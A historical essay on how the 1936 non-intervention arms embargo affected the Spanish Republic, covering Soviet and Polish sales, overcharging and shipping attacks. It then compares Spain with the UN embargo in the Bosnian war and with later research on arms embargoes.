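The Republic asked Moscow for arms on 25 July 1936, while it was still hoping for French help. The Soviet leadership had already agreed to sell it cheap fuel, but Stalin did not approve military aid until mid-September. *Operation X* (Kowalsky 2014) dates his decision to 14 September, the day after the Spanish decree on the gold. No known document connects the decision to the decree. Fernandez thinks the prospect of the gold helped draw Stalin in. Kowalsky gives more weight to ideology and fear of Germany, but thinks the gold had some influence. The first arms arrived on credit before the gold left Spain, so the timing does not show that Moscow insisted on being paid first.

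On 12 October the freighter *Komsomol* reached Cartagena with 50 T-26 tanks and their crews. Over the whole war the Soviet navy organised 64 shipments, each travelling some 3,500 kilometres through waters that hostile ships patrolled and sometimes mined. Just over 2,000 Soviet crew members and advisers also came. According to *Stalin Spain and the Making of a Warlord* (Roberts, 2023), Stalin himself decided which arms to send, how many, and what to charge the Republic for them.

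The Soviet Union sent its best tanks and aircraft, and for some months they outclassed what the Rebels were getting, but the small arms were much poorer. Kowalsky, drawing on the British historian Gerald Howson, describes rifles from eight countries, in ten types and six calibres. Nearly a quarter were French and Austrian rifles from the 1880s that fired an 11 mm cartridge, obsolete since about 1900. The first deliveries were worse. Gilmour (1998), in *Hard bargaining for bullets*, a review of Howson's *Arms for Spain*, repeats his finding that nearly half the rifles sent in 1936 were museum pieces with barely a day's ammunition. An army with six calibres of rifle has to deliver the right cartridge to each unit, and men who run out cannot borrow from a unit that uses a different one.

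Regular Soviet deliveries lasted from October 1936 to July 1937, then fell away. Kowalsky gives several reasons. The voyage had become more dangerous, and new German fighters and bombers had made the Soviet planes obsolete, so even a safe route would not have restored the Republic's lead. Once the gold was gone, the Soviet government would also bear the loss of any ship that sank. In October 1937 the Republic's ambassador, Marcelino Pascua, asked for a $150 million loan. In February 1938 Moscow agreed to $70 million and held back 35 tonnes of gold coin as security for half of it. It sent another $55 million in arms on seven ships around December 1938, but by then Franco was about to take Catalonia and very few of the arms could make a difference.

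### The hidden exchange rate

Howson's best-known finding, from comparing Soviet lists from 1936 and 1939, is that about $6 million of every $20 million the Soviet Union charged the Republic was an overcharge. Moscow had promised generous discounts, but it priced each item in roubles, converted the price into dollars, and showed the Republic only the result, so Spanish officials knew neither the rouble price nor the exchange rate.

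An invented example shows how this could work. A machine priced at 100,000 roubles costs $20,000 at five roubles to the dollar, but about $28,600 at three and a half. In the second case, 30 per cent of the bill is overcharge, although the rouble price is the same. The Soviet bill for military aid came to about $171 million over the war, and 30 per cent of that is $51 million. *Spanish lessons for arms dealers* (Crossland, 1998) reports the same total from the book, and the left-wing magazine Socialism Today gives it as a minimum.

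Moscow also charged the Republic for nearly everything connected with the arms. The Republic paid the travel and wages of the Soviet advisers, living expenses for their families, and a month's holiday for them all when they got home. It paid the cooks and maids at the training camps. It paid to have its gold coins melted into bars, though it had not asked for this, and it got no credit for any coins worth more to collectors than their weight in gold. The fees for selling and handling the gold came to about $14.5 million.

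Specialists disagree about whether this amounted to fraud. Ángel Viñas, the Spanish historian who first traced the gold in detail, concluded that the prices matched the value of the goods, though he knew he had not seen all the documents. Yuri Rybalkin, who worked in the Russian archives, also found no cheating. But *Spain Betrayed*, a page by the American research institute FPRI on a collection of Soviet documents, says the arms deals swindled the Republic out of millions. Saville (1999), a historian of the left, wrote that Moscow "behaved disgracefully" over the exchange rate. Raymond Carr, a historian of Spain, credited Howson in *How Stalin Ruined the Spanish Republic* with supplying the facts on which others could base their judgements. Saville and Carr were both commenting on Howson's book, so their agreement is not separate evidence.

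The overcharge is hard to measure partly because the rouble did not trade freely on world markets. A Soviet tank therefore had no market price in dollars, and the size of the overcharge depends on which exchange rate one considers fair. The secrecy is harder to excuse, because the Republic could not check the discount it was promised without knowing the rate. Kowalsky, who knew Howson's work, still thinks that the Republic undoubtedly got good value for its gold. He bases this on how the tanks and fighters performed at Madrid and Guadalajara, and by that measure a 30 per cent overcharge on machines that no one else would sell may have been worth paying.

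The Republic may also have given Moscow political influence in return for arms. José Giral, its first wartime prime minister, later said that Moscow would not send supplies until the Republic had appointed communists to important police and army posts. The FPRI page claims that Moscow was trying to make Spain a Soviet possession, but Kowalsky doubts that Moscow had the means. Soviet officials lectured Pascua as if he were a subordinate, but the Republic routinely ignored their instructions without consequences.

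### Polish arms for Uruguay

Poland was probably the Republic's second-largest supplier. In August 1936 two Spanish colonels went to Warsaw to buy arms from SEPEWE, a syndicate of Polish arms makers controlled by the army's general staff. One suggested disguising the deal as a sale to Uruguay, but both went home with nothing. Poland joined the Non-Intervention Agreement on 27 August. The first ship carrying Polish arms to the Republic left on 9 September, about three weeks before the first Soviet shipment. It is not clear whether Poland signed the agreement planning to sell arms anyway, or whether its diplomats and soldiers simply made separate decisions.

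No one has found any direct dealings between the two governments after that summer. The Republic's agents, probably working through the embassy in Paris, went to dealers in the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Germany. A dealer needed paperwork showing an acceptable buyer, which he got by bribery or forgery. Honorary consuls, often local businessmen, could sign such certificates, and one London-based trader made his arms dealing easier by becoming the honorary consul of Nicaragua. SEPEWE then sold the arms to the dealer and received its money through French banks. The ship, often registered in Panama, left port with Latin America as its declared destination and reached Bilbao or Santander about a week later. When the Rebels complained, Polish officials replied that the cargo was the trading company's responsibility once the ship had left.

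Historians have identified 54 of these shipments, half of them in 1937. They do not know the official destination of about 20. Uruguay was the stated buyer in 12 cases, Mexico in seven, Greece in six, France in five, and China, Germany or Haiti in a few. The Rebels had detailed information about the trade and bribed one shipowner, but they intercepted only about 8 per cent of the shipments, or four or five ships.

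The Republic spent about $40 million on these arms, at prices 20 to 30 per cent too high, which would mean it overpaid by $7 million to $9 million. The true amounts are uncertain, because Crossland, reporting Howson, gives £12 million (roughly $60 million at the exchange rate of the time) and a markup of 30 to 40 per cent over list price. The Spanish sales brought SEPEWE about 200 million zlotys, out of total sales of around 300 million between the world wars.

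Most of the goods were surplus that Poland had captured or bought from the Russian, Austro-Hungarian and French armies in 1918–20 and had since replaced. The tanks were French models from the First World War, though a few items, such as the Browning light machine guns, were modern. Some scholars suspect that Poland sold defective weapons on purpose. Others point out that 30-year-old rifles can still shoot, that Republican militias maintained their equipment badly, and that the Rebels used the Polish weapons they captured. Crossland reports that when the Republic's buyers complained, the seller replied, "Why should you worry? It's only to the Spanish Republicans!", which suggests that it was not very concerned about quality.

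Poland also sold the Rebels 44 old or non-combat aircraft through Portugal in 1936, so its motive was plainly money. In the summer of 1938 the foreign minister, Józef Beck, asked for sales to the Republic to stop because Franco was winning. The army kept selling, and the last ship left Gdynia a week before Poland formally recognised Franco's government. There is no sign that the Non-Intervention Committee discussed these sales, although newspapers had reported them. False papers were enough in this case because no government on the committee wanted to check them.

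### Other sellers and the French frontier

Elsewhere the Republic often did worse. In *Lies and swindles in the Spanish Civil War*, a summary of his own book, Howson (1998) describes huge bribes to ministers, officers and officials "in country after country" for arms that often never arrived or turned out to be junk. He names Czechs, Estonians, Romanians and Turks as well as Poles. Leaders of the Czechoslovak arms-selling board demanded £1 million in bribes. The Republic usually had to pay in advance, so it had little recourse when a dealer failed to deliver.

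Some of the arms came from Germany, the Rebels' patron. Hermann Göring profited from weapons sold to the Republic through Hamburg while his air force was fighting for Franco. German military intelligence also sold shiploads of rifles and machine guns to militias in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which had raised the money by public collection. When the ships docked at Bilbao, the buyers found cartridges without percussion caps, machine guns without firing pins and bombs without fuses. Buyers under an embargo could not inspect the goods before paying or sue afterwards, because the sales were illegal.

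Mexico helped openly from the start and did not cheat the Republic. But its factories were small and far away, and one estimate puts its arms deliveries at only about $2 million. It may have helped more by serving as the official destination for arms cargoes, since European governments had promised not to arm Spain but could still allow exports to Mexico.

France mattered most because it had a land border with the Republic. After it suspended arms exports to Spain in August 1936, some arms still crossed, in numbers that depended on the government of the day and on which officials were watching. The air minister, Pierre Cot, and the novelist André Malraux helped to smuggle aircraft, while police informers and right-wing agents reported what they saw. In March 1938 Léon Blum, briefly prime minister again, opened the frontier to arms, and in June his successor, Édouard Daladier, closed it. The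 border became more important as the sea grew more dangerous, and some of the Polish cargoes landed at French ports such as Honfleur and needed French permission to go further. Because a change of cabinet in Paris could open or close this supply line, the Republic could not plan a campaign around it.

### What the Republic made itself

The Republic held most of Spanish industry at the start of the war, so it could make some weapons at home. The estimates below come from several historians and differ a good deal. The last column gives monthly output, and the others give wartime totals.

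| | Soviet deliveries | Polish deliveries | Republic's own output per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 330–360 | 16–95 | None |
| Artillery and mortars | 1,040–1,900 | About 800 | 100 |
| Rifles | 415,000–500,000 | 75,000–200,000 | 1,000 |
| Rifle and machine-gun cartridges | 862 million | 180–210 million | 10 million |
| Artillery shells | 3.4 million | 0.8 million | 0.3 million |
| Hand grenades | 0.5 million | 1.5–2 million | 0.7 million |

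Spanish factories did well with simple supplies that an army uses in large quantities, such as shells. At 300,000 shells a month, they would have matched all the shells the Soviet Union sent in less than a year. But at 1,000 rifles a month, they would have needed more than 30 years to match the rifles it sent. Their 10 million cartridges a month came to only 20 for each man in an army of half a million. The Republic could not expand production much, because it lost the industrial north in 1937.

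### The attacks on shipping and the Nyon Conference

Nearly everything the Republic bought abroad had to travel at least part of the way by sea. Most of Spain's diplomats had gone over to the Rebels and tipped them off, especially from American ports, about which cargoes their warships should stop. The Italian submarine campaign of August 1937 added to the danger, and the Soviet government formally accused Italy of sinking two Soviet freighters. On the night of 31 August an Italian submarine fired torpedoes at the British destroyer HMS *Havock* but missed.

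Britain and France called a conference at Nyon in Switzerland, which opened on 10 September. Britain blocked a French attempt to invite the Republic, and Germany and Italy refused to come. Within four days nine governments had agreed that their navies would sink any submarine that attacked a neutral merchant ship. Britain and France agreed to provide the 60 destroyers for the patrols, and a second agreement on 17 September extended the rules to surface ships and aircraft. In the text, the governments blamed unidentified pirates and did not name Italy, which joined the patrols in November.

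Submarine attacks fell sharply, although Britain and France knew that Italy had already paused its campaign before the conference ended. The attacks increased again early in 1938 after the patrols were relaxed, and died down when the full patrols returned. Even so, the Nyon conference shows that Britain and France could enforce a rule in the Mediterranean within weeks when their own ships were at risk. They did not make the same effort to stop arms reaching Franco.

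The agreement was of limited help to the Republic because it left out Spanish merchant ships. The other governments thought that protecting them would amount to taking sides in the war. The Rebels and Italians turned to bombing ships from the air.

### What the gold was worth

Howson's $51 million, the Polish markup and the fees on the gold add up to about $75 million in losses, or a tenth of the $769 million that the Republic spent abroad. That is a heavy surcharge, but a government at war could have survived it. Bribes and advance payments for arms that never came would raise the figure by an unknown amount. Rifles that arrived without the right cartridges, and shipments that came months after the battle they were meant for, probably did the Republic more harm than any financial loss.

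Spending the reserve also contributed to inflation at home, because the gold had backed the peseta. Wholesale prices in the Republic's zone doubled between July 1936 and March 1937, while in the Rebel zone they rose by 13 per cent. Another cause was that the Republican government was printing most of the money it spent.

The Republic's gold mainly bought it time. Soviet tanks and planes went into action in the same week that the gold left Cartagena, and they helped to hold Madrid in November 1936. The Republic had been richest that summer, when the Rebels were still weak and an early delivery might have counted for most, but it could buy little then because it lacked willing sellers. By August 1938 it had about two tonnes of gold left in Moscow, and after that it could fight only for as long as Stalin was willing to lend.

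## How far did the embargo decide the Spanish war?

The delivery figures leave little doubt that the embargo hurt the Republic more than the Rebels, but it is much harder to say whether the Republic lost the war because of it. Historians who think it did stress how late and irregularly the Republic's arms arrived. Others answer that the Republic received a great many arms and lost because its army was worse and its politicians quarrelled.

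### What each side received

The table shows deliveries from the three governments that sent the most. A range means sources disagree, and a dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

| | Germany to the Rebels | Italy to the Rebels | Soviet Union to the Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 700–800 | 670–763 | 648–1,000 |
| Tanks | About 110 | 150–157 | 300–360 |
| Artillery, without mortars | — | 1,800–2,000 | 1,186–1,500 |
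| Machine guns | — | About 3,400 | About 20,500 |
| Foreign troops | 16,000–19,000 | 73,000–80,000 | 2,000–3,000, plus 32,000–50,000 in the International Brigades |

The International Brigades were units of foreign volunteers recruited from September 1936 by the Communist International, the Moscow-led organisation of communist parties. The table excludes Polish arms for the Republic. It also excludes the 70,000 African soldiers whom Romero Salvado counts on the Rebel side in *Could the Spanish Republic Have Defeated Nationalist Rebels*, because they belonged to Spain's own army.

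The low Soviet figures are the best documented. Yuri Rybalkin, working from Russian archives, counted 648 aircraft, 347 tanks, 1,186 guns and 20,486 machine guns, and Roberts repeats his figures. *The Spanish Civil War* (2015), a short article in the magazine Military History Matters, gives an upper limit of 1,000 aircraft but mentions conflicting accounts in the Soviet archives. Some of the gap may come from counting aircraft made in Spain. According to HistoryNet, local factories built perhaps 300 Soviet-designed I-15 fighters, which would bring the total to about 950.

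The Italian side is also well documented. *Włosi w wojnie domowej w Hiszpanii*, a Polish article on the Italians in Spain, describes a history by Rovighi and Stefani with about 1,300 pages of documentation, and an earlier study by John Coverdale based on Italian, Spanish and British archives. But sources count aircraft differently. The bombers, assault planes and fighters in Spartacus Educational's *Italy and the Spanish Civil War* add up to 671, while totals near 760 presumably include transport and reconnaissance planes. For Germany, London Review of Books (2015) gives 732 combat aircraft. *That arsenal score in full*, Morris's 1998 review of Howson's book, gives some 800, from an air force that never had many more than 3,000.

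Older totals for arms deliveries are less reliable. Books published in Franco's Spain in the 1960s and 1970s claimed that the Republic had received at least as many arms as the Rebels. Howson found documents showing that these figures were untrue, but reference books around the world had already repeated them. Campos, in *La historiografía en torno a la internacionalización de la Guerra Civil española*, warns that communist propaganda also distorted the record and that historians still have only limited access to the Russian archives.

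On paper, the Republic was well supplied with tanks and machine guns. But the machine guns jammed, according to *Soviet T-26 tank*, a page from the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War, and *Why Did the Republicans Lose the Spanish Civil War?* (Clifford, 2020) counts at least 90 types of small arms in Republican hands. The tanks lost much of their value once Germany sent the Rebels large numbers of anti-tank guns.

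Soviet shell deliveries show how much timing matters. Clifford says the Soviet Union sent only 1.2 million shells, roughly what the British army fired in one day in September 1918. Roberts gives 3.4 million, nearly three days' worth at that rate. But Kowalsky cites shipping lists for the last seven Soviet ships, around December 1938, that include 1,382,540 shells. If Roberts's total includes these, about two in every five shells came when the war was almost over.

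### The case that the embargo was decisive

Howson argues that the embargo was devastating and left the Republic with "only a small fraction of what they needed", even for defence. Many specialists agree that foreign governments largely determined the result. *Why did the Republic lose the war?* (2010), the epilogue of a history of the war, lists Paul Preston, Ángel Viñas and several others whose research supports this view.

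Their argument starts with the first weeks. Soviet arms reached the Republic more than two months after the first German planes reached the Rebels, and by then Franco's troops had marched most of the way to Madrid. According to the historian Brian Sullivan, Italian planes helped give the Rebels control of the air almost everywhere until mid-November. On 7 August, Soviet military intelligence reported to Moscow that, on the internal balance of forces, the Republic had every chance of winning, but that German and Italian help made its position much worse. The briefing, which Roberts quotes, was confidential and came before Moscow had sent any arms, so military intelligence had little reason to flatter the Republic.

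Contemporaries unsympathetic to the Republic also blamed its lack of arms. *La guerra de España* (Moradiellos, 2006) quotes a confidential report from November 1938 by the British military attaché, Major E. C. Richards. He gave the Rebels' constant material superiority on land and in the air as the first reason for their success, and their better officers and NCOs as the second. He called the embargo's effect on the Republic's arms supply disastrous, whatever its intent, and noted that the Republic had to use many of its weapons without qualified instructors. His report is stronger evidence than Hitler's remark to the Italian foreign minister in September 1940 that "Without the aid of both countries, there would be no Franco today", because Hitler wanted Spain to feel indebted to him.

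### The case that the Republic would have lost anyway

Other historians give more weight to what happened inside Spain. Raymond Carr and Juan Pablo Fusi wrote in 1979 that the Rebels won through better leadership, better discipline and a unified war government, although they too thought the Rebels had received more foreign help.

The Republic was divided over its aims as well as by quarrels among ministers. Moradiellos describes three rival programmes in the Spain of the 1930s: democratic reform, authoritarian reaction and social revolution. The Rebels represented only reaction, while the Republic had to hold reformers and revolutionaries together, though many of the revolutionaries wanted to abolish the kind of state the reformers were defending. Manuel Azaña, the Republic's wartime president, ranked its enemies while in exile in 1939. He put Britain first, for supporting the embargo, followed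 by disunity on his own side, the German and Italian forces, and finally Franco.

The Republic had to build its army almost from nothing. By Clifford's count, only about 2,000 professional officers stayed with it. It formed 153 brigades in little more than six months, but training often consisted of a few days of parade drill. Vicente Rojo rose from major to chief of the general staff in less than a year, and Juan Modesto commanded an army corps of 30,000 men at the age of 30. Some militia commanders could not read. After the war, Rojo himself listed poor command at every level, alongside the shortage of weapons, as a reason for the defeat.

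The Republic's attacks of 1937 are also evidence that the embargo alone did not decide the war. When the Republic attacked at Brunete in July, near the end of the regular Soviet deliveries, its army was as well supplied as it ever was. The attack surprised the Rebels and then stalled. Romero Salvado blames the Rebels' material superiority, but the stall is also consistent with an army whose officers could plan an attack but had too little training to exploit its initial success.

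These explanations overlap, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. An army with 90 types of small arms is harder to train, and a government that depends on Moscow for tanks finds it harder to limit communist influence. Moradiellos argues that foreign supply shaped how well each side could build an army, run a war economy and keep up morale at home. This argument is convincing up to a point, but the Republic's factions were already at odds before the war, and its army would have been missing three-quarters or more of its officers regardless of who sold it rifles.

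### Madrid in late 1936

The Rebels reached Madrid in early November 1936 expecting to take it, just as the Soviet weapons came into use. A Soviet I-15 fighter shot down a Junkers 52 on 4 November, and the faster I-16s first fought enemy planes a week later. A review in The Spectator (1990) of a book on the war's aircraft credits the Soviet planes with ending daylight bombing of the city. The Rebels failed to break in, and Romero Salvado writes that they even considered the possibility of defeat. Franco's best troops had beaten nearly everyone they met since August, but their advance stopped when their opponents had modern tanks and aircraft.

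Other things had changed besides the equipment. The first 500 men of the International Brigades began service at their Spanish base on 14 October, two days after the first Soviet tanks landed. That month the government began turning its militias into a regular army on the Soviet model, and the Soviet military attaché, Vladimir Gorev, directed much of Madrid's defence. The attackers were also short of men. So Madrid is good evidence that foreign help could save the Republic, but we can't use it to separate the effect of the weapons from that of the advisers, the volunteers and the new organisation.

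This evidence also covers only defence. The Republic's best result in the following months came in March 1937 near Guadalajara, where its aircraft caught an Italian division on the ground and nearly destroyed it. That victory saved Madrid again but won back little territory. Equal or better weapons seem to have been enough to stop the Rebels, but there is no example of the Republic using them to drive the Rebels out.

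### The failure of supply in 1938

By 1938 the two armies were closer in skill. Richards wrote that the Rebels had better officers and NCOs until nine months or perhaps a year earlier, which would be between November 1937 and February 1938. If Richards was right, the Republic lost Catalonia after most of the gap in leadership had closed, but while the Rebels were still better equipped.

The battle of the Ebro fits this account. On 25 July the Republic's army crossed the river and advanced up to 40 kilometres, a month after France had closed its frontier to arms. The Rebels needed nearly four months to win the ground back. The Republic could not replace the equipment it lost, while Germany rearmed the Rebels, who had taken Catalonia by February 1939.

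Weapons do not explain everything that happened that year. The Republic's commanders chose to stay and fight a long battle of attrition that their supplies could not support. They had a political reason, since a European war would have brought them allies and one looked close in September. Franco was worried enough to promise Britain and France his neutrality on 27 September. Two days later, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to give Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and Republican morale collapsed. In February 1939 the German ambassador to Franco listed the Rebels' advantages, putting better morale first, then superiority in the air and in artillery.

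The Republic still held about 30 per cent of Spain when some of its own officers and politicians revolted in March 1939, hoping to negotiate. Republican forces fought each other and the front dissolved. By then the Republic had no real prospect of winning, so although the revolt shortened the war, it explains how the war ended better than why the Republic lost.

### Three claims about the embargo

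The claim that the embargo hurt the Republic more than the Nationalists has the best support, from archival counts, both sides' financial records and hostile observers. Germany and Italy sent the Nationalists about twice as many aircraft as the Soviet Union sent the Republic, supplied them on credit, and kept sending them until the end of the war. But the Republic would have faced some handicaps even without an embargo, including the long sea route from the Black Sea and the diplomats who betrayed its shipments.

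It is unclear whether the embargo lengthened or shortened the war, because that depends on which alternative it is compared with. Azaña thought that a sealed frontier and coast would have left both sides without ammunition within days and forced them to make peace. If he was right, an embargo that everyone obeyed might have ended the war in 1936. Open arms sales from July 1936 might also have shortened the war, by helping the Republic crush the rising while Franco's best troops were stuck in Morocco. From 1937 on, open sales would more likely have prolonged it, as Soviet aid did.

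The claim that the Republic would have won without the embargo has the weakest support, and people often confuse it with a broader one. Romero Salvado concludes that the Republic would have won had there been no African troops, no German and Italian aid and no embargo, which doesn't show what ending the embargo alone would have done. The rising would very likely have failed if no foreign government had helped it, since Franco could hardly have moved his army in time. But ending the embargo would not have stopped Germany and Italy, and they might have sent more aid.

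Open arms sales would have had the best chance of changing the war in late July 1936, when Mussolini was still hesitating. French planes sent openly to Madrid might have kept Italy out. But Hitler had already decided to intervene, and France had only old planes to offer.

Without the embargo, the Republic would have gained less later in the war. The roughly $75 million it lost to overcharging and fees would have bought nearly 50% more arms at the prices Moscow charged, and it could have chosen rifles and cartridges that matched. But to regain the lead in the air, it would have needed fighters as good as the new Messerschmitts. The Soviet Union did not yet make any, and Britain and France needed their best models for themselves.

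Moradiellos thinks the international setting was crucial, but he is more careful about the embargo. He considers it highly unlikely that the Republic would have collapsed so completely without it. The war could then have ended in a negotiated peace, which he says looked possible in the summer of 1937, the following winter and again in the summer of 1938. In those years, open arms sales would more plausibly have led to a settlement than to a Republican victory.

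## Did other embargoes have the same uneven effect?

The Spanish Rebels fought mostly with weapons they received after the embargo began, so Spain is weak evidence about what an embargo does for a side that already has the weapons it needs. The Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995 is better evidence, because one side began it with nearly all the tanks and heavy guns.

### Bosnia and Resolution 713

Yugoslavia, a federation of six republics, began to break up in June 1991, when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence. The federal army, largely under Serbian control, attacked them. The European Community and the United States stopped arms exports to Yugoslavia in July. On 25 September the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 713, which ordered every state to stop all deliveries of weapons and military equipment to the country. This order was binding in international law, unlike the declarations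 of 1936.

Yugoslavia's government had welcomed the Council's meeting, and under the resolution the UN would consult it before changing the embargo. It had little to lose by cooperating. *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman 2007), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and Uppsala University, reports that the federal army held all the major weapons, while the republics' defence forces had only small arms. Yugoslavia also had a large arms industry, which later supplied other embargoed countries, including Iraq. Serb forces reportedly supported the embargo.

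Bosnia became independent only after the embargo began. Its Muslims and Croats voted for independence in early 1992. Serbs made up about 31 per cent of the population, and most of them boycotted the vote. Rigby (1994), in *Bosnia-Hercegovina*, a paper for the Canadian parliament, writes that European ministers hoped recognising Bosnia would prevent a war, although the Serbs had repeatedly threatened one. Recognition came on 7 April 1992, and full-scale war began at once. The embargo was by then six months old, and it now applied to a government that had inherited very little of the Yugoslav army. When that army formally left Bosnia in May, it handed most of its heavy weapons there to the new Bosnian Serb army under General Ratko Mladić.

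The gap was still large three years later. In August 1995, the Los Angeles Times article *Bosnia Seen as Ill Prepared for End of Arms Embargo* estimated that the Bosnian Serbs had 80,000 men, about 450 tanks and 800 artillery pieces, while the government side had 200,000 men, 45 tanks and 80 artillery pieces. The Serbs therefore had 25 times as many tanks per soldier. The true ratio may have been lower, because the 200,000 included Bosnian Croats, whose weapons the estimate may leave out.

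Accounts of the Bosnian government's supply of small arms differed. James Phillips (1995), in *Lift the Arms Embargo on Bosnia*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote that fewer than one in three of the government's potential fighters had a weapon. A few weeks later, the weapons analyst Paul Beaver said the government could now arm every soldier in its army, unlike a year earlier. Both may be right, since Phillips was counting everyone the government could have mobilised.

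Rifles were enough to hold a trench but not to take ground from an army with tanks. In June 1995 Bosnian government troops tried to relieve the Serb siege of Sarajevo and captured the road between the main Serb garrison and the Serb headquarters at Pale. The Serbs counter-attacked with tanks and artillery, and the troops withdrew. "We didn't have enough weapons to stay," a senior commander said. One foreign analyst thought the government might have suffered up to 5,000 casualties in the offensive.

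### Two buyers under the same embargo

Croatia was under the same embargo as Bosnia and also had to buy through brokers, but it armed itself much better. It spent more than $1 billion in three years, almost all on the black market. It bought German-designed anti-tank rockets in Singapore, Israeli submachine guns, Russian grenade launchers, and attack helicopters from former Soviet-bloc stocks. With Slovenian help, it also expanded its own tank factories. By August 1995 it had about 700 armoured vehicles and more than 2,000 artillery pieces, and it had halved the tank lead of the Serbs who held Croatia's Krajina region.

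Croatia had a long coast with two good ports, and a ceasefire from January 1992 gave it time to buy weapons and train. It also bought just after the Cold War, when armies across Eastern Europe were selling surplus weapons. The Spanish Republic also had a coast, and more money than Croatia in real terms, but its enemies were sinking its ships and it never had a long break from fighting. A state that buys through brokers can evidently do well if it has time and many willing sellers.

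The Bosnian government had no usable port and no ceasefire. Most of its arms had to cross Croatia, which had fought the Bosnian government until early 1994 and did not want it to become too strong. Croatian officials and local warlords took a share of each shipment or charged a fee. Bosnian officers complained that Croatia was the only country really enforcing the embargo. The Spanish Republic had depended on France in a similar way, since a change of cabinet there could open or close the frontier, but Croatia also took a cut. Bosnian officials said they paid far more than open-market prices. Unexplained night flights brought American-made rifles, and Bosnian factories made mortars and ammunition, but few howitzers or tanks got through.

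### The reversal of 1995

In early August 1995 the rearmed Croatian army overran the Krajina within days. NATO aircraft began bombing Bosnian Serb positions on 30 August. In the following weeks Croatian and Bosnian government troops took much of western Bosnia. The Bosnian Serbs had held about 70 per cent of Bosnia since 1992 and ended up with roughly half. The parties initialled a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio, on 21 November.

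The next day the UN Security Council (1995) set out a timetable for lifting the embargo. The full embargo would stay in place for 90 days after the Secretary-General reported that the parties had formally signed the agreement. For the next 90 days, states could sell light weapons but not heavy weapons, mines, military aircraft or helicopters. The remaining bans would then end, once the Secretary-General had reported on how the parties were carrying out the agreement's arms-control terms.

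The embargo was thus still in force when the Serbs lost their advantage. Their tanks and guns had helped them take most of Bosnia and hold it for more than three years, but they did not win the war. They had few men for a front that Phillips puts at 1,600 kilometres, a neighbouring army had grown strong, and NATO intervened. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered. The Bosnian government's own arms purchases probably mattered less than any of them, since it never acquired heavy weapons in the numbers it wanted.

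### The comparison with Spain, and the case against lifting the embargo

In December 1994, during the Bosnian war, the Los Angeles Times commentary *1930s Redux in Bosnia* called the results of the Spanish and Bosnian embargoes similar, because each denied arms to the victim while the aggressor had plenty. It also mentioned Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935. The League of Nations banned arms sales to Italy, which already had all the arms it needed, but did not block oil sales, which could have crippled the attack. Ethiopia is a closer match for Bosnia than Spain is, because Italy, like the Bosnian Serbs, had its weapons before the embargo began, while Franco was still asking for his.

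Tapani Lausti, a Finnish journalist living in Spain, was more sceptical of using this history. In openDemocracy's *The politics of intervention*, he noted that supporters of intervention in the Balkans had cited Spain as a warning against waiting too long. He replied that governments intervene for their own interests, and that outside meddling there had made things worse at every stage.

The legal case for lifting the embargo resembled the one the Republic had made in 1936. Phillips argued that the embargo violated Bosnia's right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Both houses of the US Congress voted in the summer of 1995 to end American participation, but President Clinton vetoed the bill.

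Opponents of lifting the embargo mostly argued that new weapons would come too late, not that the embargo was fair. UN and Western officials expected that Bosnian troops would need at least three months to receive heavy weapons and learn to use them well, and the Serbs would have every reason to attack before then. Philip Gordon of the International Institute for Strategic Studies cited the fear that there would be "no Bosnians left" by the time the army was ready. Mladić said he would welcome an end to the embargo because his men would capture the weapons, and analysts thought this was partly true. Nearly 25,000 UN peacekeepers were also in the country, and Phillips himself wanted them out first. He accepted that lifting the ban would cause more bloodshed in the short run.

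The Spanish case gives this argument some support, since the shells the Soviet Union sent in December 1938 were of little use to an army about to lose Catalonia. But a three-month delay is a weak reason to keep an embargo through more than three years of war. If the Council had lifted it in 1992, the government would have had time to train tank crews and gunners, though it would also have faced a Serb offensive when its army was weakest.

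### Research on arms embargoes in civil wars

Tierney (2005), in *Irrelevant Or Malevolent*, argued that UN arms embargoes in civil wars tended to be either irrelevant or harmful. Governments rarely enforced them, and suppliers who broke the rules profited. He particularly criticised impartial embargoes, which cover every side, because enforcing them can shape a war in "unpredictable and immoral ways". He wanted the UN to use impartial embargoes less and to reform partial ones, which cover only selected groups.

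If Tierney is right, stricter enforcement is not always an improvement. A strictly enforced embargo favours the side with larger stockpiles, while a leaky one favours the side with better suppliers. In Bosnia, stricter enforcement would have kept rifles from the government while the Serbs kept their tanks. In Spain, it would have hurt the Rebels, who depended on deliveries.

A later embargo on Yugoslavia, from 1998 to 2001, also had an uneven effect. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2002), in *Sanctions Sans Commitment*, found that almost nobody enforced it except Serbia, one of the parties it covered. Serbia had the old Yugoslav army's arsenal, and it sent troops to the border with Macedonia to cut off supplies to the Albanian rebels it was fighting in Kosovo. The price of an AK-47 rifle reportedly rose from 50 to 1,000 German marks.

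Cortright and colleagues treat such price rises as a sign that an embargo is working, because it doesn't have to stop every weapon if it makes weapons expensive enough. By that test, the Spanish embargo worked only against the Republic. The test is useful for judging enforcement, but it has to be applied to each side separately.

Cortright and colleagues also describe the embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which they judged futile because both sides had stocked up and neither needed new weapons quickly. The two countries had spent about $1 billion on arms in the two years before their war, and the Security Council imposed a binding embargo only in May 2000, after the fighting had begun.

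Fruchart and colleagues studied all 27 mandatory UN arms embargoes from 1990 to 2006, asking separately whether each one reduced the flow of arms and whether the target then behaved as the Council wanted. For civil wars, they measured behaviour by whether the parties carried out peace agreements and by the level of fighting. Behaviour improved in only a quarter of the yearly observations. In West Africa, seizures of small arms and ammunition sometimes coincided with a lull in the fighting, which resumed once new supplies arrived. Targets with stockpiles or their own arms factories had less need for imports, and an embargo's effect also depended heavily on whether neighbouring states guarded their borders.

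In *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, Bove and Böhmelt (2021) compared how arms imports changed in countries next to a war under embargo and in countries next to a war without one. They used this comparison because countries near a war often buy more arms anyway, fearing that it will spread. Their data covered major weapons such as aircraft, tanks and artillery from 1960 to 2018. Direct imports into embargoed countries fell, but exporters that sold less to them sold more to their neighbours, whose imports rose by more than 70 per cent relative to the comparison group.

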